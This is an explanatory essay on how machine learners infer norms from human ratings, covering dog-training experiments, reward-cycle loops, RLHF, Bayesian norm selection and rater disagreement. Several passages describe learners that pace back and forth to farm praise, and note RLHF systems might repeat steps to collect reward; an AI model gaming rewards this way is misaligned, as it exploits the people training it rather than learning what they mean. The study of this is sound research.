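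Punishing mistakes only helps if the rewards for recovering from them don't outweigh the punishment. Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for each step the right way along the path, −0.5 for each wrong step, +0.5 for leaving the garden and +1 for reaching the house. From the last path tile, the dog can step down into the garden (−0.5), step left onto the path (+0.5), and follow the path back to where it started (+0.5, +0.5). With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this lap forever is worth about 2.09, while going into the house is worth 1. A delivery robot that earns approval whenever it backs out of someone's way would have a similar incentive to get in the way first.

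The alternative in Ho and colleagues' study is an action-signaling learner, which treats feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. If it starts by treating every action as equally likely to be correct, it needs only a weight for each action. A rating of f multiplies the weight of the rated action by exp(2f), and the probability that an action is correct is its weight divided by the total for that situation. So +0.5 multiplies the weight by 2.72, −0.5 divides it by 2.72, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The calculation has no term for future feedback, so the prospect of later praise cannot lead this learner off the route.

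The two kinds of learner are related. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that action-signaling amounts to a variant of Q-learning that adds up the feedback for each action and ignores what comes next. An engineer could therefore remove the loops by setting the discount close to zero. But Ho and colleagues point out that a short-sighted learner cannot carry what it has learned over to later actions, so it needs feedback on each step separately.

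### What 39 dog trainers did

Which learner suits people depends on how they give rewards, and Ho and colleagues measured this directly. In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated 24 single moves that covered every possible step on the grid. Each move came from a different dog, so a dog's earlier moves couldn't influence the ratings. People gave their ratings on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

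The researchers also asked the teachers how a dog would feel about certain combinations of feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 teachers said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. The team used these answers to find loops that a dog would enjoy according to the teachers' own judgement, without assuming that a treat is worth exactly two words of praise. Thirty-six of the 39 teachers produced at least one positive reward cycle. The longest loop the researchers examined goes up and along the path, down through two garden tiles and back to the start, and it earned +1.20 on average (95% interval 0.83 to 1.61).

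Experiment 1b found no detectable difference between physical and verbal feedback. It gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only words. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced positive reward cycles. The cycles therefore don't seem to result from mixing incentives, such as a shock or a biscuit, with messages, such as praise, on one scale.

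Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. The teachers may instead have meant to set incentives and done it badly, since few people check a reward scheme for loops. The experiment can't fully exclude this, and the paper notes that even researchers who understand reinforcement learning create positive reward cycles by accident. Either way, designers can't safely build a learner that adds up the numbers people supply. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on the experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximizing learner.

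### When approval means "allowed"

The researchers grouped the 39 teachers by their pattern of feedback and found two large clusters, with eight people who fitted neither. Fifteen teachers marked correct actions, rewarding steps towards the house and punishing steps away from it. Sixteen marked permitted places, rewarding any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punishing any step into the garden. Most of these 16 understood the task, since only five had failed to mention the house when they described the goal beforehand.

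Marking permitted places suits a reward-maximizing learner badly, because the learner can keep collecting reward by walking back and forth. It can also mislead an action-signaling learner, even though that learner isn't trying to collect reward. On the path tile above the start, the dog can go up (correct), down (back to the start) or right (into the garden), and each option begins with a one-third probability of being correct. If the dog goes down first and receives +0.5, the probability for down rises to 58% and the probability for up falls to 21%. On its next visit the dog goes down again, receives another +0.5, and the probability for down reaches 79%. It will keep moving between the two tiles with growing confidence.

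This follows from the published formula, but Ho and colleagues did not test it. They say only that the style may not fit action-signaling in other settings. The learner might recover if it occasionally moves at random, or if the teacher loses patience and starts scolding.

The problem is that the model assumes every situation has exactly one correct action, so praise for one action counts as evidence against all the others. But the teachers who marked permitted places meant that the path was allowed, and a norm can allow several actions at once. If bystanders approve when the lift robot asks, and would have approved equally if it had yielded, an action-signaling learner will take their approval as a sign that yielding is wrong and asking is required. A learner can avoid this only if "either is fine" is among the norms it considers, which is decided in the inference step.

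### Rewards for what comes next

All four formulas attach a score to something the learner has already done. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people often have the next action in mind. They had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Players used the mouse to send messages between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The instructions described all messages as feedback, and Sophie was an ordinary Q-learner that treated every message as a reward for the current state of the kitchen.

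Eight of the 18 players aimed fewer than half of their object messages at the object Sophie had last used. The researchers then looked for rewards that could not be feedback on something she had done. When Sophie faces the shelf and an empty bowl is on it, she has done nothing with the bowl to reward, so a player who rewards the bowl can only be telling her to use it next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray in this situation. Several said in interviews that they had been trying to point her to an object.

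A learner that applies such a reward to past behavior learns something the person didn't intend to teach. For example, if the lift robot is standing in the doorway, a passenger might smile and nod to wave it inside. If the software treats the nod as feedback on what the robot was doing, it will record approval of blocking the door. Thomaz and colleagues proposed a separate button for guidance, an early example of combining instruction with evaluation.

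About 70% of the players' rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly making mistakes. Some of them believed that she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative messages because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Ho and colleagues' dog trainers used reward and punishment about equally, but they had to respond to every move on the grid, including the bad ones. Teachers who can choose when to give feedback may leave out much of the disapproval, which reveals the most about what a norm forbids.

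Sophie also complicates the case against reward-maximizing learners, because thirteen players successfully taught her the task. One player failed, and a software error cut four sessions short. Her discount was 0.75, lower than in many of the examples above but not low enough to rule out loops in principle. Bad mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt and sent her back to the start. Treating ratings as rewards therefore risks positive reward cycles, but some tasks provide fewer opportunities for them than others.

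### Do teachers adapt to the learner?

An obvious objection to the dog experiment is that real teachers watch their pupils and adjust. If a dog started pacing up and down the path for treats, its owner would surely stop giving them. The players in Sophie's kitchen did adapt. Many tried object messages at first, then stopped when they noticed that these had no special effect. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see that feedback was working.

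MacGlashan and colleagues found that a learner's past behaviour changes how people rate its present behaviour. Participants watched a virtual dog make three trips to a goal and rated each step from −50 to +50. On the third trip, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was not the shortest. The first step of that trip received an average rating of +9.8 when the dog had walked straight through the forbidden tiles on its first two trips, −18.3 when it had taken that same route, and −10.8 when it had taken the best route.

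This is evidence against the assumption in TAMER and policy shaping that an action deserves the same score whatever the learner did before. It only partly supports COACH. A dog that repeats its usual route is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. Under COACH, a dog that gets worse should also get harsher feedback than one that stays mediocre, but it did not. People seem to compare an action both with the learner's record and with the behaviour they want.

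Ho and colleagues also studied feedback over a longer period. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight days. They believed they were teaching it, but the researchers had scripted its progress, including two perfect days and a final day on which it walked the six-step loop through the garden. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, about half as much as in the first experiment. In Experiment 2b, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. Their rewards for correct steps along the path began at around 0.9 and fell by roughly 0.05 a day. The loop's average dropped to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

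So teachers do cut their rewards, and with enough time they may cut them far enough to eliminate that loop. But they were responding to a dog that had learned what they were teaching, and the objection holds only if they also respond to a dog that is exploiting them. Experiment 3a tested this with 180 people and six kinds of learner. Two were action-signaling and four were reward-maximizing. The reward-maximizing learners differed in whether they planned ahead with a map of the grid and in how optimistic they were about untried tiles. Each person trained one dog for ten days, and the researchers said that a bonus would depend on how well the dog later did alone.

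People taught all six learners to stay on the path. Only the action-signaling learners reliably went on to enter the house, while the reward-maximizing ones lingered on the path to collect rewards. Teachers did not reduce their rewards any more for a dog that exploited them than for one that learned properly. They gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting teachers. Two further experiments, each with 180 people, gave the same overall result. One removed the learners' random moves, and the other replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

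In simulations, a teacher succeeded with all six reward-maximizing learners by rewarding only the final step and mildly punishing entering the garden or walking backwards. People could have used that strategy but didn't, at least within ten short days on one small map and without knowing how the dog learned. Explaining how the learner works might not help much. Chuang and colleagues had several hundred people train Q-learners with different settings, and showed some of these people in real time how each possible piece of feedback would change the learner's internal numbers. This helped only weakly. People taught best when the learner had a small discount factor and a high learning rate, which make it behave much like an action-signaling learner.

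Fading rewards cause a separate problem for TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off. TAMER had treated the small reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying, which was now below its estimate for driving. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback strengthens the behaviour. In the same study, COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who used teaching methods that COACH was designed to exploit.

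### Punishment as a message

People who punish usually want the other person to understand why. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Gollwitzer and others in which participants could punish somebody who had wronged them. Seeing the offender suffer satisfied participants only if the offender also showed that they had taken the punishment as a message.

A reward-maximizing learner can't interpret punishment as such a message, because it only weighs punishment against reward. The teacher's scolding meant "stay out of the garden", but the dog keeps looping through the garden because three praises outweigh one scolding. This misreading is serious when the feedback is meant to teach a norm. People who scold a robot for pushing into a lift don't mean that it may push in whenever its mail is valuable enough, but a learner that adds up feedback will behave as if they did.

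A learner who treats a scolding as a signal avoids the arithmetic but still has to interpret the signal. Ho and colleagues cite research on the praise/criticism paradox. Learners took praise as good news and criticism as bad when they believed the teacher did not know their ability, but the effect reversed when they believed the teacher did. Praise for an easy task suggests the teacher expected little, and criticism suggests the teacher thought the learner could do better. The action-signaling model does not capture this because it treats feedback only as a signal of whether the action was correct, although Ho and colleagues think it could be extended to include the teacher's opinion of the learner.

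This kind of inference may explain why people teach with punishment so much more than other animals do. A punished animal often can't tell which of its actions led to the punishment. *Social Is Special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that evaluative feedback works best as information about an action's value, and that learning from it depends on working out what the teacher intends. People are unusually good at this, but the learners described so far do it only in a rudimentary way.

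### Which reading existing systems assume

Zhang and colleagues' survey shows that, as of 2021, researchers were still using all of these readings. Cobot, the chat-room program, and a controller for a prosthetic arm both treated feedback as reward. The arm's trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and the software counted silence as 0. The controller learned useful movements when the feedback was consistent and did worse when it wasn't. Other teams had extended TAMER and COACH to learn from raw video-game images, and a version of TAMER trained on the Atari game Bowling eventually played better than its trainers.

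According to the survey, whether these algorithms learn the right behaviour depends critically on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes. Some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mostly punish, and some hardly respond. Their experience with pets and the instructions they receive also affect how they give feedback. One team told some trainers that the learner would treat their silence as approval, and told others that it would treat it as disapproval. To perform well, the learner had to interpret silence the way each group had been told it would. A designer can at least tell raters how the software will treat silence and a middling score. The learner could also try to infer each trainer's habits during training, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

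RLHF, the procedure used to train chatbots, combines two readings of a rating. When developers fit the reward model, they treat a rater's choice as noisy evidence that one behaviour is better than another. When they then train the chatbot, the reward model's score becomes a quantity for the system to collect. A chatbot that writes one answer and receives one score cannot go back and earn that score again. But if a developer trains a system on long tasks and scores each step separately, the system could learn to repeat the same steps to collect more reward.

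Preference comparisons offer some protection. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for robots and games in which raters compare two short clips, and the method treats their preference as depending on the total reward in each clip. Anyone who compares a dog pacing the path with a dog entering the house will prefer the one entering the house, so the fitted rewards have to give pacing the lower total. This works only if a rater sees the pacing. The clips in that work lasted one or two seconds, which would be long enough to show a dog walking well along a path but too short to show that it had been pacing for hours.

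## Working out which norm the ratings support

A learner can interpret every rating as the rater meant it and still learn the wrong norm. People rate only some of the situations a robot will meet, and several norms may fit those ratings but differ on the other situations. More ratings of the same kind don't show which norm is right, even if they come from more people.

### Three norms and one set of ratings

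The lift survey's twelve situations varied the person's burden, the person's position and the urgency of the mail. Suppose the learner is choosing between three norms:

- Norm A: yield unless the mail is urgent. This requires yielding in 6 of the 12 situations.
- Norm B: yield to anyone with a heavy load or in a wheelchair. This requires it in 8.
- Norm C: always yield. This requires it in all 12.

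Under Bayes' rule, the learner starts with a prior for each norm, which is the probability it assigns to that norm before seeing any ratings. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the ratings if that norm were the right one. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose all the ratings come from ordinary deliveries where the robot met someone carrying a heavy load or using a wheelchair. All three norms require yielding there. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, the probability that they approve of yielding is 0.9 under every norm. A hundred approvals therefore multiply all three priors by the same number, which the rescaling cancels, so norms that each began at one third stay there. The learner has become very sure about yielding to burdened people on ordinary deliveries, but it has learned nothing about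 urgent mail or empty-handed people.

At least two of the norms disagree in eight of the twelve situations, so in principle they are not hard to tell apart. If four situations were drawn at random, the chance that none of them would be among those eight is only about 1%. But a robot is rated only in the situations it meets on its rounds. If its building has no urgent mail, it will never get ratings for the urgent-mail situations needed to tell the norms apart.

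A designer can supply them by asking about two situations:

1. The mail is urgent and the person is in a wheelchair. Norm A lets the robot go ahead, while B and C require it to yield.
2. The mail is ordinary and the person has empty hands. Norm B lets the robot go ahead, while A and C require it to yield.

If a rater approves of yielding to the wheelchair user and disapproves of yielding to the empty-handed person, the likelihoods are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for A, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for B and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for C. With equal priors, B's posterior is 0.81 / 0.91, or about 0.89, so two well-chosen questions were enough to distinguish the norms when a hundred ratings were not.

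| Yielding to the wheelchair user (urgent mail) | Yielding to the empty-handed person (ordinary mail) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Approves | Disapproves | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Disapproves | Approves | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The calculation assumes that raters disapprove of yielding wherever their norm doesn't call for it. Real raters may well approve of a robot that is more polite than it has to be. If half of them would, the same two answers leave B at 0.76. Asking whether it would be *wrong* for the robot to take the lift is safer, because the answer depends directly on the rater's norm and not on whether they like extra politeness.

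The bottom row shows two disapprovals, which none of the three norms makes likely. A learner with equal priors would have given them a probability of only about 6%. A fourth norm, "yield to burdened people unless the mail is urgent", would have given them 81%, but the learner isn't considering it. If the same questions keep getting the same answers, C's probability falls towards zero and A and B stay tied. Bayes' rule compares the norms on the list and cannot add one, so a designer has to check whether every listed norm makes the answers improbable, as well as which norm comes out ahead.

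### Examples that somebody chose

There is still one way to learn from the uninformative ratings, and people seem to use it. May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates it with a friend who owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one out of sight and rolls it twelve times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided die would have had to land on its lower numbers twelve times in a row. The rolls are about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one, (10/6)¹².

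This is the size principle: when several hypotheses fit all the examples, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains most from each example. If a norm covers a number of situations, its size, and someone picks n examples at random from among them, then

likelihood = (1 / size)ⁿ

Suppose the building's manager picks four situations to illustrate when the robot must yield, and all four involve ordinary mail. If she had norm C ("always yield") in mind, each pick had an even chance of involving urgent mail, so the probability of four ordinary-mail picks was 1 in 16. Under norm A, she could only have picked situations with ordinary mail, so the probability was 1. The picks therefore favor A over C by 16 to 1, which matches the formula's (12/6)⁴.

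If the same four situations came up by chance one morning, A gains no support. The mail was ordinary because of the postal timetable, and would have been whichever norm people held. A stored log of those four meetings could look identical to the manager's lesson. If the learner mistakes the log for a lesson, it will become confident, without evidence, that urgency excuses the robot. The opposite mistake will make it discard what the manager was trying to convey. So whoever collects the ratings has to record who or what selected each situation, along with its rating.

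Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), proposed that the size principle, which psychologists already used to explain word learning, also explains some fine distinctions in moral rules. Many rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. A child who hears "don't steal" doesn't usually conclude that they must prevent thefts. The things people do are a subset of the things they do or allow, so a rule against only doing is the smaller hypothesis. If parents correct only acts, the size principle favours this narrower rule.

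The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments, in which participants saw examples of someone's action causing an outcome and were told that these broke a rule. They extended the rule to other actions of the same type, but not to cases in which someone failed to prevent the outcome. The researchers had to include such failures among the examples to teach a rule that covered them. Likewise, if people scold the lift robot only for blocking the doors itself, it will not learn from the scolding or the size principle to move a parcel that somebody else left in the doorway.

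The size principle can't be the whole explanation. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out that people settle on the narrow rule after a single example, which gives the smaller hypothesis only a modest advantage. They suggest that people have already noticed that most rules concern acts and so expect the next one to do so too. They call this an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like, and it works as a prior. The expectation could instead be innate, which the single-example result doesn't rule out.

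People are also less strict than the formula. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an imaginary island with two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, some of whom wore ribbons in each group. In a video, four ribbon-wearers from one group were each identified as breaking a rule by wearing one. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the first group's share of the island's population. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four offenders to come from a group that made up 20% of the population, but not from one that made up 80%.

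| Sampled group's share of the island | Share applying the rule to the other group | Prediction for a learner with equal priors | Prior odds for the wide rule needed to match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | about 2 to 1 |

Adults responded to the size of the group in the direction the principle predicts, but they applied the rule far more widely than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a possible bias towards inclusive rules. The last column, worked backwards from their published figures, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. If everyone shared one prior, it would be the same in each row, but the values in that column differ by a factor of about a hundred. People may vary a lot in their priors. Some may also have doubted that the video's four examples were drawn at random,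 in which case the coincidence would mean little to them. In a second study with 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults, while younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the group's size.

For someone building a norm learner, the gap between the columns matters more than its cause. A teacher who expects a robot to generalise like a person may think four examples are plenty, but a robot that applies the size principle with equal priors will infer a much narrower rule from the same four. Taken to its limit, the principle always favours the hypothesis that covers only the examples, so a learner without a prior favouring wider rules would never generalise.

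### Reward functions that no data can separate

The lift example has only three norms and twelve situations. A reward function can assign any number to any action in any situation, so far more reward functions than norms can fit the same evidence. Ng and Russell drew attention to this in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour.

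*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity would remain if the learner had infinite data. It groups together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, whether demonstrations or comparisons, so a learner could not tell them apart however much of that data it had. Whether this ambiguity does any harm depends on how the learned reward function will be used. If every function in a group leads to the same behaviour, an engineer who only wants good behaviour can pick any of them.

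One such harmless change is potential shaping. Attach an arbitrary number Φ to each situation, with 0 for the end of the task, and alter the rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Suppose the discount γ from the previous section is 0.9, and Φ is 2 at the lift and 0 in the corridor and on the top floor. The robot earns an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for arriving at the lift and loses 2 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which cancels the gain. This happens whether the robot rides up or rolls back into the corridor, so it can't gain extra reward by going back and forth, and the best course of action stays the same.

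The altered rewards would badly mislead anyone who inspected them to find out what the robot had learned, because they appear to contain a rule against leaving the lift that no one holds. An ambiguity that does no harm when the robot uses the rewards to choose actions can therefore still matter when someone uses them to state norms. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, these are separate uses with different tolerances for ambiguity.

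Ambiguity can also become harmful when circumstances change. The delivery robot in the survey never shared the lift because it could not do so safely. A learner could therefore give sharing any score without contradicting the observations. If the building buys a smaller robot that can share and loads the old reward function into it, that arbitrary score starts to guide the robot's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced ambiguity by collecting data from several tasks or by combining different kinds of data. Asking raters about an imagined shared ride would be an easy way to do this.

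### Telling values from mistakes

Questions that separate the norms work only if the answers reflect what people value. Someone who approves when the robot pushes in may think that urgent mail comes first, or may have misjudged how long the wheelchair user had been waiting. These two explanations support different norms. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish such explanations.

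They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

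Take a person who always steps aside for robots. Three accounts fit perfectly:

- The person values stepping aside and acts on it.
- The person values nothing and steps aside mechanically.
- The person hates stepping aside and always chooses the worst option available.

Only the first account sounds sane, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help to pick it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. A realistic account of a person is long because it has to describe many particular biases, while the mechanical account needs little more than a description of the behaviour. And putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns any realistic account into its opposite while making the program barely longer.

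Observing people in more environments doesn't remove the problem either, though it removes some other ambiguities. A learner that knows nothing about human rationality may therefore pursue nearly anything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever such a learner does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sane account would be the shortest, so the paper calls its central claims semi-formal. A practical reader may also object that nobody would build a learner with no assumptions about people. This fits the paper's conclusion that designers need "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. The paper notes that people often agree about when someone is being irrational,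 and infers that they must already share such assumptions.

Every system that learns from ratings relies at least on the assumption that people tend to approve of what they think is right. Few would dispute this, and it rules out the perverse account, in which people approve of what they think is wrong. The disputes are about finer assumptions, such as whether a robot's plea that its mail is urgent informs raters or manipulates them.

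### How far to trust the rater

In the Bradley–Terry formula, raters err more often when the options are close. A reliability coefficient, β, sets how error-prone they are overall:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (r(B) − r(A))))

When β is 0, the rater picks at random, and as β grows, the rater comes closer to always picking the better option. Many systems leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when β is set incorrectly.

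They found that overestimating reliability does much more damage than underestimating it. If a rater never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the data under any β, so a learner that underestimates reliability only ends up less confident. If the rater does err, the likelihood of the error under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises, so a learner that overestimates reliability can reject the true reward function because of a single error. For example, if someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward function, which is 0.37 when β is 1 and 0.007 when β is 5.

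Suppose the true norm is C, always yield, and the rater disapproved of yielding to the empty-handed person by mistake. A learner that assumes a 10% error rate gives norm B a probability of 0.89, while one that assumes 1% gives it 0.99. If an engineer tells the learner to stop asking at 95% certainty, the one that assumes 1% settles on the wrong norm after two answers. The one that assumes 10% asks again and may correct the mistake.

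Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring people's reliability first. They give people a known goal, ask for feedback that serves it, and fit β to the results. In simulated grid worlds, fitting β worked nearly as well as knowing its true value. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on intense moments, even though neither bias is random error. It didn't help when they were optimistic and overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no value of β imitates that bias well.

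They also tested fitting β with seven people, who compared routes and steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the steering but made no difference for the comparisons, which people nearly always got right anyway. The benefit was largest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it could then avoid the kind people were bad at. A test with seven users on one artificial task is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

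For norms, a collector could copy the procedure by giving raters a made-up house rule and counting how often they apply it correctly. This would measure carelessness, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding that all the raters share, such as a belief that the robot can use the stairs.

Without such a measurement, ratings can't separate the raters' reliability from the strength of the norm, because β and the gap in reward appear in the formula only as a product. If 75% of raters prefer asking to yielding, the product is 1.10. That could be a gap of 2.20 judged by careless people (β = 0.5) or a gap of 0.55 judged by careful ones (β = 2). The option with the highest reward is the same either way, but if the engineer adds a fixed penalty for late deliveries, the robot's trade-off between the norm and lateness will depend on which gap is correct.

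### Features that come along with approval

Norms A, B and C are made of features a designer would think of. A reward model that takes in video or text can also pick up spurious features, which nobody had in mind but which happen to accompany whatever people approve of.

Suppose the lift robot always says "sorry" when it yields and keeps quiet when it refuses. Six of eight raters prefer the clip in which it yields, so the fitted gap between the clips is 1.10. Let the reward model give a weight to yielding and another to each "sorry". The data require only that

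weight for yielding + weight for "sorry" = 1.10

The model could put all the weight on yielding or all of it on the apology. Training commonly penalises the sum of the squared weights to keep them small, and this penalty is lowest when the weight is split equally, at 0.55 each. The model then predicts every comparison in the collection as well as it could, and it will do equally well on a test set from the same source, where the robot also apologises whenever it yields.

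The fault appears when an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high score. Yielding with one apology scores 1.10, but taking the lift while saying "sorry" three times scores 1.65, even though no rater saw or approved of that behaviour.

The problem can be fixed by also having raters compare the robot yielding silently with the robot refusing and apologizing. If six of eight prefer the silent yielding, the weight for yielding *minus* the weight for "sorry" must also be 1.10, and both equations hold only if the weight for "sorry" is zero. This is another separating question, but a designer can ask it only after suspecting that the apology might matter. A video contains thousands of other features that might matter, such as the robot's speed, the lighting, and the direction the robot faces.

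Human learners face the same ambiguity. In the island experiment, for example, the four offenders might all be Hibbles wearing ribbons, so the rule could be about ribbons, Hibbles, or Hibbles with ribbons. Partington and colleagues had to score the answers to allow for all three. Hardly anyone would seriously consider a rule about the lighting in the video, though, because people know roughly what rules tend to be about. A reward model has that knowledge only if its earlier training supplied it.

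### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing cases. Competent people use a norm's purpose to judge when to bend it, and Arnold and Scheutz think that data on behaviour cannot convey this purpose. They mention a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in the middle of a kerb ramp at a crossing and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road. Waiting for a clear signal and keeping one's distance are sound norms, but part of their purpose is to avoid trapping someone who has no other way through.

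Their first argument against learning from observed behaviour is that it doesn't show why people act as they do. Something people always do in a certain context may be obligatory or merely advantageous, and something they never do may be forbidden or merely pointless. Seeing someone do something doesn't prove that it is allowed either, since they may be getting away with a violation. Praise and blame narrow down the possibilities, but they come without reasons. A learner that has only seen people avoid pushing each other has no grounds for pushing a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a lorry.

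People can also follow the wording of a norm without serving its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a shopper who brings twelve enormous cases of bottles to a till for twelve items or fewer, and an interrupter who, when asked to stop talking, refuses to speak for the rest of the meeting. Neither breaks the rule, but other people roll their eyes and trust them a little less. A learner that looks for open disapproval will probably miss these reactions.

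The two researchers also apply the criticism to RLHF. They ask how many comparisons it would take to teach "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect" across all the settings where these apply, and whether a hundred or a thousand would be enough. They add that comparing equally bad actions makes little sense, and that judgements about conflicting norms depend on arguments, which a click does not record.

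*Learning social rules* reaches a similar view from psychology. It distinguishes learning a rule from understanding it well enough to ask whether it serves its purpose. Someone with that understanding can spot a loophole and improve the rule, but a pupil who learns exactly what the examples support will reproduce the loophole.

Part of this argument is the rival-norms problem in another form. The purpose of yielding to someone with a heavy box might be to spare them the strain of holding it, or to show respect for people over machines. These purposes call for different behavior once the person has put the box down, and a rater could be asked about that case. Whenever a purpose affects conduct, some question can reveal it, so the claim that data *cannot* convey it is too strong. The serious difficulty is that there are too many questions to ask and nobody can list them beforehand. Arnold and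 Scheutz offer examples and reasoning but no experiment, so they leave open how many comparisons a given learner would need.

That number depends heavily on the prior. Children learn rules from a handful of corrections, apparently because they already expect certain kinds of rule. A language model also starts with a lot of relevant material, because people constantly explain, excuse and argue about norms in writing. Text that says "let the person in the wheelchair go first" also gives the reasons. A reward model built on a language model therefore doesn't have to infer why people queue from ratings alone.

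Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, general knowledge gives B, yielding to burdened people, a prior of 0.80, with 0.05 for A and 0.15 for C. After the uninformative ratings from ordinary deliveries, the learner now has a sensible favourite instead of a three-way tie. If this building does put urgent mail first, the answers to the two separating questions will probably favour A and raise it from 0.05 to 0.65. The prior narrows the choice, but the local raters can still overrule it. If A's prior were 0.001, the same answers would raise it to only 0.03, and the raters would have to repeat them several times before the learner favoured A.

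The reply to Arnold and Scheutz is a good one, but it depends on the prior being right about cases that nobody will check. What people have written about lifts is almost entirely about other people, and the norms for robots may differ. The writing also contains bad norms along with good ones. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, objects that a system which learns its norms purely from evidence will learn good ones only if it happens to get good evidence. He wants designers to build in basic moral norms as guard rails and leave only the changing social norms to feedback. That would help keep the robot from learning bad norms in a building full of rude raters, but somebody would have to decide in advance which norms are basic.

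All these calculations also assume that the raters share one norm and sometimes make mistakes. If a third of the raters in the building believe that urgent mail comes first, the learner will treat their answers as careless mistakes.

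## Combining ratings from people who disagree

Raters who share a lift may disagree about an act because it affects them differently, not because some of them are mistaken. The Bradley–Terry formula still fits one set of scores to all of them.

### Seventy small gains, thirty large losses

Suppose 100 people who use the building choose between two policies for the robot: taking the lift or yielding. Seventy of them can use the stairs and would get their mail sooner if the robot took the lift. If yielding counts as 0, they value the robot's taking the lift at +1 each. The other thirty use wheelchairs and have no other way upstairs, so they value it at −10 each. The average is

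0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

The robot should yield if the aim is to maximise average welfare. But the reward model is trained only on the votes, seventy for taking the lift and thirty against, so the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of taking it. The votes would be the same if the wheelchair users' loss were −1,000, because each comparison records which option a rater prefers but not how strongly.

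Training can then enlarge the majority's advantage. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), under ideal conditions each option's share after training is proportional to its original share multiplied by exp(k × score). The weaker the penalty for drifting from the original model, the larger k is. If the robot started out taking the lift half the time, it would end up taking it 70% of the time with k at 1, and almost 99% with k at 5.

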